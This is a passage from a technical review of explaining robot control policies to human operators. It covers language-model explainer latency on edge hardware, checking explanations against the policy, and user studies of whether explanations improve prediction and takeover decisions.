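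One of these examples shows why that matters. When the policy raises the level in one tank, the level may first dip. A user asks why the policy doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds to prevent this dip. In their main text, Kim and colleagues conclude from the simulation that the opposite action immediately eased the dip in the first tank but worsened the dip in the second. But according to the full answer to the user in their supplement, the opposite action made control worse both immediately and in the long term. Both versions sound convincing, and a user who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

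According to the supplement, the researchers also corrected an error in their SHAP tool, which slightly changed its results but, they report, did not affect their main conclusions. A language model would have described results with a larger error just as fluently, because it receives the tool's output and has no independent access to the policy.

Kim and colleagues report no response times. Each answer needs at least two consecutive calls to a remote language model, one to choose the tool and one to word the result, and the tool itself takes time to run. Questions that need new code take longer. A 20-second delay would last one control step in the tank simulation, but on the ship the whole manoeuvre could be over before the operator got an answer.

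### The first word and the complete answer

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A 20-word English sentence has roughly 27 tokens. The model first processes all the text it receives, called the prompt, and then produces the answer one token at a time. The time to the first token depends mainly on the length of the prompt, and the remaining time mainly on the length of the answer. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a quick first token doesn't guarantee a quick complete answer.

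Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, measured both parts on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer often used in robots. They tested models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Each token took about 0.024, 0.10 and 0.187 seconds, respectively. (One of their tables prints 0.010 for the middle model, but their text and measurements support 0.10.) For the time to process a prompt of I tokens, they fitted the formula

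aI² + bI + c

with different constants for each model. Together, these figures give the following estimates for a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 27, if the model starts its answer immediately.

| Model size | First token | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 8 billion | 1.1 s | 3.8 s |
| 14 billion | 2.0 s | 7.1 s |

Showing each word as soon as it is ready saves the operator time. The middle model generates about seven words a second, faster than people read. An operator who starts reading at the first word would finish the sentence after about 6.1 seconds, instead of 8.8 if they waited for the complete text.

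Robot studies usually measure only how long a model takes to give a complete answer. *DynaHMRC* (2026) timed language models that planned tasks for a team of robots and checked camera images. *LocalNav* (2026) timed a remote model that guided a robot searching for objects, and *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) timed models that chose emergency landing sites.

| Measurement | Where the model ran | Mean time to complete answer |
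|---|---|---|
| *DynaHMRC*, Qwen3-4B | Jetson AGX Orin on the robot | 12.4 s |
| *DynaHMRC*, Qwen3-4B | Desktop computer | 4.2 s |
| *DynaHMRC*, GPT-4o | Remote | 6.1 s |
| *LocalNav*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Remote | 10.9 s |
| *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Remote | 3.8 s |
| *Drones that Think on their Feet*, GPT-5 | Remote | 25.8 s |
| *Drones that Think on their Feet*, InternVL 2.5 | Device on the local network | 8.6 s |

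None of these models was explaining a policy, and their answers could be much longer than an operator would want. In *DynaHMRC*, the Jetson produced an average of 335 tokens per answer, at 27 tokens per second. At that speed, a 27-token explanation would take about one second, plus the time to process the prompt. The slowest answer took 20.1 seconds on the Jetson and 14.1 seconds with GPT-4o, more than twice GPT-4o's average.

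Neither onboard nor remote models have a general advantage in the table. To compare them fairly, *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (2026) measures delay from image capture until the robot receives the final text. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical delivery delay of 30 milliseconds per token. A 27-token answer would then arrive 0.8 seconds later, which could cancel much of the time saved by a faster server.

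### Shortening the wait

The simplest way to save time is to generate shorter explanations. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) found that, on a Jetson, models that output robot movements one token at a time need 20 to 52 milliseconds per token. One of them took 6.3 seconds, 99 per cent of which went to generating 208 tokens. Cutting an explanation from 20 words to eight would reduce the time needed both to generate it and to read it.

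Developers should also avoid models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models may produce their first token quickly, but the operator gets nothing useful until the reasoning ends. In a test on exam questions, Kubwimana and Huang found that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model took an average of 143 seconds per question, while an ordinary model of the same size took 2.5. The reasoning model answered 62 per cent correctly and the ordinary one 58 per cent. An explainer that already has the right evidence may need little reasoning.

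The robot can shorten the prompt by noting events as they happen, such as "turn to port began, wall 12 metres to starboard", and giving the model these notes instead of raw logs. By Kubwimana and Huang's formula, reducing the prompt from 2,048 tokens to 512 would cut the 8-billion-parameter model's time to the first token from 3.5 seconds to 0.4. The notes may omit something the operator later asks about, so the robot should keep the full record as well.

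Smaller models are usually faster but make more mistakes. In the TalkToAgent tests, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong kind of tool for about one question in 40, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did so for about one in nine. However, size is an unreliable guide to speed. Khatib and colleagues found that versions of Llama 3.2 were both faster and more accurate than versions of Phi-2 that used a similar amount of memory. Developers therefore have to time each model on the robot's own computer, with its other programs running. *LocalNav* estimated that its Jetson could write about 400 tokens in ten seconds, but planned for only 200 because other programs needed the same processor.

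A robot can also give a short answer first and more detail on request. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) tested answers of different lengths for a robot arm that inspects computer drives with a human coworker. A rule-based program compared two runs of the task using an ontology, a formal description of the things in the robot's world and how they relate. At the highest level of detail, the program's accounts averaged 1,789 words, which a language model cut to about 132. In a second test, the language model shortened its own accounts from about 121 words to 61 when the user asked for less.

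Even 61 words take about 15 seconds to read, so an operator should see a short explanation first. A template could immediately display "Turning to port because the wall is close" while a language model prepares a longer account, which the robot would discard if the operator didn't ask for it. Developers could also have a language model write sentences before the ship sails, correct them by hand, and let the robot choose among them during the manoeuvre. This would give the operator more natural wording without the delay or the risk of new errors.

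### Checking the answer against the policy

A language model's answer needs checking because it can be false even when it is well worded and based on good evidence. A check that compares only the words can miss serious errors. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured whether their shortened texts kept the original meaning by counting the words each shared with its original, and scores averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 out of 1. But "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contradict each other and would still score a perfect 1, because they contain the same words.

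A better check compares each claim with the robot's records and the policy. Suppose the explanation is that the bow thruster is pushing to port because the wall is 12 metres away, and that the thruster would be idle at 25 metres. A program can look up the recorded distance, then run the policy with the distance changed to 25 metres. Each run takes well under a millisecond for the docking network. For a policy that uses camera images and takes 38 milliseconds per run, testing ten altered states in sequence would take 0.38 seconds. As with any counterfactual, the altered states must be possible.

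Claims about an action's purpose take longer to check. To check that a push begins a turn that will bring the ship alongside the quay, the program has to simulate the rest of the manoeuvre, which may take up to 2,500 sequential steps. It also needs a simulator that resembles the real harbour.

Using a second language model to judge the answer is more flexible but slower, and the second model may make the same mistake as the first. TalkToAgent uses such an evaluator for program code, but not for the explanations users read. Each repair needs three calls, to the debugger, the coder and the evaluator, and the system allows up to ten attempts. If each call took 6 seconds, about the average for GPT-4o in *DynaHMRC*, one repair would take 18 seconds and ten would take three minutes. In the procedure as printed, the evaluator runs only if the first version of the code crashes, so code that runs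 the first time but does the wrong thing would not be checked.

For short explanations, the biggest drawback of checking may be that the operator waits longer for the first word, because a program can't check a claim until the language model has finished writing it. With the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the operator would see the first word of a 20-word answer after 3.8 seconds instead of 1.1, even if the check itself took no time. For an eight-word answer, the wait would be about 2.2 seconds.

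Developers can mostly avoid this problem by using the language model only to interpret the question, which it did well in both HEXAR and TalkToAgent. The model would output the name of a tool and a few settings, the tool would query the policy, and a template would turn the result into a sentence. Answers would sound less natural and the system would handle fewer questions, but the language model could no longer invent a reason. It could still choose the wrong tool, so the display should show which question it is answering, for example "Why the turn to port: the wall is close."

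## Whether people understand explanations given during operation

An explanation can match the policy and arrive in time but still give the operator a wrong idea of what the robot will do next. Researchers can detect this only by testing the people who read the explanation, and few researchers have done so with a running robot.

### What researchers can measure

Researchers can test understanding most directly by showing people an explanation, describing a new situation and asking them to predict what the robot will do. For example, an operator who has understood that a wall caused a ship's push to port should expect a weaker push when the wall is further away. The test needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because many actions are easy to guess, such as a ship turning away from a wall.

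Researchers can also ask operators what would have to change for the robot to act differently. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this is a poor test of counterfactual explanations because they usually contain the answer. If the display shows that the bow thruster would be idle with the wall at 25 metres, an operator can repeat that figure without understanding the explanation.

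Task performance is closer to what an operator needs, but it is harder to score. If the policy fails in 10 of 100 dockings, an operator who never takes over makes the right choice 90 times, so researchers have to count missed failures and unnecessary takeovers separately. The result also depends on the operator's steering skill, which is unrelated to the explanation.

Questionnaires can measure trust and satisfaction, but more trust is an improvement only in situations the policy handles well. A display that raised operators' trust as much before a collision as before a successful docking would make the ship more dangerous, so an average trust score is of little use by itself.

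Mental effort matters because the operator has other things to watch. Many researchers measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other kinds of load. Others use response time as a rough substitute. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants with explanations took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario and those without took 3.68, which was not a significant difference. The paper concludes that the explanations added neither load nor processing time. But these times included watching a video and writing an answer, and the standard deviations were 2.57 and 3.09 minutes. An operator may have only five seconds, and an extra five seconds of reading could easily go undetected amid so much variation.

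### Why approval is weak evidence

Many studies ask people only whether they find an explanation useful. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024), 468 people rated on a seven-point scale how useful each of a household robot's explanations was for understanding its action. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that combined the robot's goal with the belief that prompted the action, such as the belief that it was nearly mealtime.

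The participants never had to use the explanations they read. Someone may find "it was nearly mealtime" a helpful explanation of why the robot cooked and still not know whether it would cook if nobody were at home. The rating measures whether people feel they understand, and a familiar or smoothly worded reason can produce that feeling even if it is incomplete or false.

The same limit applies to the main evaluation of success probabilities. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They analysed answers from 183, after excluding those who had finished in less than five minutes. Participants saw images or videos of eight robot actions, including two by a real Nao, a small humanoid robot. For each action, they were randomly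 given one of two kinds of explanation. A robot that had moved east, for instance, gave either an action value of −0.411 or a 65.6 per cent chance of reaching its goal. Participants rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

| Participants, by their own rating of their machine-learning expertise | Action value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low expertise (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
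| High expertise (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The gap for non-experts is too large to be due to chance, but bare action values were a weak baseline. A short sentence about the robot's surroundings would have been a stronger one, and Cruz and colleagues plan to make that comparison.

The participants also could not check the percentages. Some came from the formula that had overestimated a bad action's chances in the six-room simulation, and participants would probably have found a wrong figure as useful as a correct one. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure trust and propose to test comprehension in later work.

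Non-experts also gave slightly higher ratings when the robot compared its action with an alternative. Their average rating for explanations using probabilities was 7.25 when the explanation covered one action and 7.88 when it compared two. This evidence is weaker because, in each setting, the researchers used one action for the direct question and a different action for the comparison. They also tested whether each average differed from the middle of the scale, not whether the two averages differed from each other. Even if people do prefer comparisons, that would not show that comparisons help them predict what a robot will do, and a field experiment raises doubts about whether adding contrasts helps.

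### A robot in a university entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024) tested people's understanding of a robot they had just encountered. They left an ARI, a social robot with a tablet on its front, unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. The robot tried to start conversations with passers-by.

The robot used a fixed rule to choose whom to address. For each person in view, it multiplied its confidence that it had correctly detected the person's body by an engagement score, which depended on the person's distance and whether the two were looking at each other. If the highest result passed a threshold, the robot looked at that person, waved and said hello. Otherwise it greeted nobody in particular.

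When someone began to use the tablet, the robot paused this behaviour and showed a photograph of its latest decision, with the people in it labelled by letter. The program had generated the explanation automatically from that decision, by a counterfactual search on a causal model. It assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

- The control group read only what the robot had done, such as trying to get Person A to talk to it.
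- The reason group also read why, for example because Person A was looking at the robot.
- The counterfactual group read the reason and what the robot would have done otherwise, for example that it would have tried Person B if Person A had been looking elsewhere.

Each participant then answered one question about what the robot would do if a man called Bob were also in the scene. Bob was usually two metres away and looking at the robot, and the question changed one fact about him. In the two groups with explanations, this was the same kind of fact as in the explanation. Participants could choose from three decisions, one of them correct, or answer "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.

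The test attracted 115 people. Love and colleagues excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once, which left 92.

| Group | Participants | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correct answers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 14 |
| Reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 16 |
| Reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 13 |

The paper gives the means and standard deviations, and the estimates in the last column are the whole numbers that fit them best. It reports that the reason group predicted the robot's behavior significantly better than the control group. The group that also read the counterfactual sentence did not differ significantly from the control group and did significantly worse than the reason group.

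Love and colleagues offer two possible causes. The extra sentence may have given people too much to take in. In the paper's English example, it lengthens the explanation from 16 words to 36, which increases the reading time from about four seconds to nine. The sentence may also have misled people about the robot's preferences. When they read that the robot would have addressed Person C if C had been very engaged, some people may conclude that it preferred C and settled for A, although the rule contains no such preference.

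A shorter counterfactual might help if length is the problem, but if people infer false intentions, the robot should state its rule, such as addressing whoever seems most engaged. The researchers couldn't tell which cause was responsible because they measured neither confusion nor mental effort. They note that van der Waa and colleagues also found no significant gain in prediction when an advice system gave contrasting, rule-based reasons.

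The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. By the estimates above, the reason group gave only two more correct answers than the control group. The difference between their means is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.23, so an ordinary comparison would not be significant. The paper uses regressions, but their results are hard to reconcile with the means. In the regression for the two groups given explanations, the type of explanation accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in scores, while the means and standard deviations imply about 1 per cent. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The main tests also had only modest power. By the paper's own calculations, they had a 77 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size when comparing all three groups, and a 69 per cent chance when comparing the two explanations.

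Participants averaged 0.37 when the explanation and question concerned distance, but slightly below zero when they concerned eye contact, engagement or confidence in detection. People may find distances easier to reason about than internal scores, though the groups were too small to establish this. If so, reasons such as "the wall is close" might be easier to understand on the ship than reasons based on the rate of turn.

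The experiment has an advantage over video studies because the participants had met the robot and read about an actual decision it had made. But one question can't show whether a person could predict the robot's behavior over a whole day. The program could find exact reasons because the robot followed a short rule, which a learned policy doesn't have. Participants also had no time limit for reading, and the robot stood still while they answered.

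### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but it played a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank that had to attack one of the four objects around it each turn. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

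The 124 participants were students who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. One group saw only the game and the agent's actions. Another also saw saliency maps, which marked the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group instead saw reward bars, which showed how many points of each kind the agent expected from each possible attack. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

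At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with the explanation for their group. Their predictions therefore depended on what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of the agent's basic principles.

Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. People also learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. The agent expected penalties for attacking friends because it had sometimes chosen its targets at random during training. All eight participants who noticed this flaw in its estimates had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, ten had seen saliency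 maps.

The results for prediction were much less encouraging. A longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), found no evidence that any group's predictions improved with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while a participant with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and guessed wrong.

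Reward bars helped people predict the agent's decisions when its strategy was surprising. The agent ignored enemy tanks, even those threatening a friendly city, unless a tank was the only enemy in view. Only 19 participants correctly predicted one such decision, and about two-thirds of them had seen reward bars. At four other decisions, at least 75 per cent of people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could not have helped them much.

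*Mental Models of Mere Mortals* suggests giving explanations on demand, so that they help people who need them without overwhelming the rest. This seems reasonable for a game, but a robot's operator may not notice that anything needs explaining.

Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Those who saw both felt more hurried than the researchers expected from the separate effects of the two. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others, whereas someone supervising a moving robot would have to take in the same information in seconds.

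People may also need practice before they can read a saliency map. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants matched maps to clips of a Pacman game and used the maps to explain and predict the player's moves. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. An operator who first sees a display during an emergency would have had no practice with it.

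### Displays for developers and seafarers

Gjærum and colleagues, who worked on docking, tried to address overload by proposing two displays of the same attributions, one for developers and one for seafarers and operators.

The developer's display plots the attributions, the ship's state and the thruster commands at every step of a docking attempt. Shading marks the difference between the network's commands and the tree's, so a developer can see where to trust the explanation less. Gjærum and colleagues consider the display too slow to read in real time.

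The seafarer's display shows a picture of the ship in the harbour. The picture shows each thruster's force and direction where it acts on the hull, along with the total force and turning moment on the ship, so the seafarer does not have to combine five numbers mentally. Beside the picture, the display shows the inputs reduced to four items.

| Item on the display | Inputs it combines |
|---|---|
| Distance to berth | Distances ahead and to the side |
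| Velocity | Forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn |
| Obstacle | Distance and direction of the nearest obstacle |
| Heading | Difference from the desired heading |

The program calculates an item's importance by adding the absolute values of the attributions for every input in its group, across all five thruster outputs. For example, if the distance to the nearest obstacle has an attribution of 0.5 for the bow thruster and −0.1 for each of the other four outputs, it contributes 0.9 to "Obstacle".

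This makes the display quicker to read but discards information the seafarer may need. A large value for "Obstacle" shows that the obstacle mattered, but not whether it made the ship push harder or less hard, which the seafarer has to work out from the picture.

The sum also gives every output the same weight. The absolute attributions for each output normally add up to 1, so the angles of the two stern thrusters account for two-fifths of the total, even when those thrusters produce no force and their angles have no effect on the ship. The display could then show a high value for an input that influences only those two angles. Weighting each output by its effect on the ship would reduce this problem.

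Gjærum and colleagues report no tests of either display with developers or seafarers. They recommend that the intended users evaluate how efficiently the displays communicate and how they affect trust. Researchers could stop a simulated docking, show seafarers the display for five seconds and ask which way the bow will move next. Another group could see the same picture without the four importance values. The picture alone might provide most of the benefit, in which case the values could be left out and seafarers would have less to read.

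### Decisions under time pressure

A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared people's decisions to take over from a robot with and without explanations, and none that tested comprehension using a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The earlier experiment in the entrance hall used a rule-based robot, and the one with reward bars used a game. Cruz and colleagues showed people robots trained by reinforcement learning but collected only ratings.

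Research on automated driving comes closer to the operator's situation. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) cites one experiment on explanations that accompany a request to take over, and another on how explanations affect driving performance, cognitive load and trust. Such experiments could help show whether drivers can use an explanation while they prepare to act. Researchers would still need to check the results on a robot whose operator must decide whether to intervene at all.

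Other recent driving experiments measure how drivers take over control but appear to leave explanations out. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) gave drivers in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' notice before roadworks, and varied the form of the request and what the driver was doing beforehand. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combined three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks. It used questionnaires and eye movements to measure how well drivers understood the situation, and recorded how quickly and how well they took over. Either experiment could test whether explanations help or distract drivers if some of the trials included one.

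Time pressure may also make people want more help. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), participants decided how to respond to an automated vehicle's suggestions. They told interviewers that they most needed assistance when they had too little time to decide or when the stakes were high. These were also the times when they could read the least. Drivers in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed typically took over within seconds, so an experiment that gave people minutes to study a game is weak evidence about a driver or an operator in a hurry.

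Two studies from 2026 examined what prompts people to intervene when they supervise a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when it became inefficient or failed. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

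*Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks while it was still learning. They tended to intervene when its progress stalled. The researchers estimated that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the task. Many interventions therefore replaced a reasonable action with a worse one, and an explanation that helped people to leave the robot alone could be as valuable as one that prompted them to act. Neither study appears to have given its operators any explanations, so their results provide a baseline for testing whether explanations improve interventions. That test would have to include failures in which the robot keeps moving smoothly, because operators already have a reason to look when a robot stalls.
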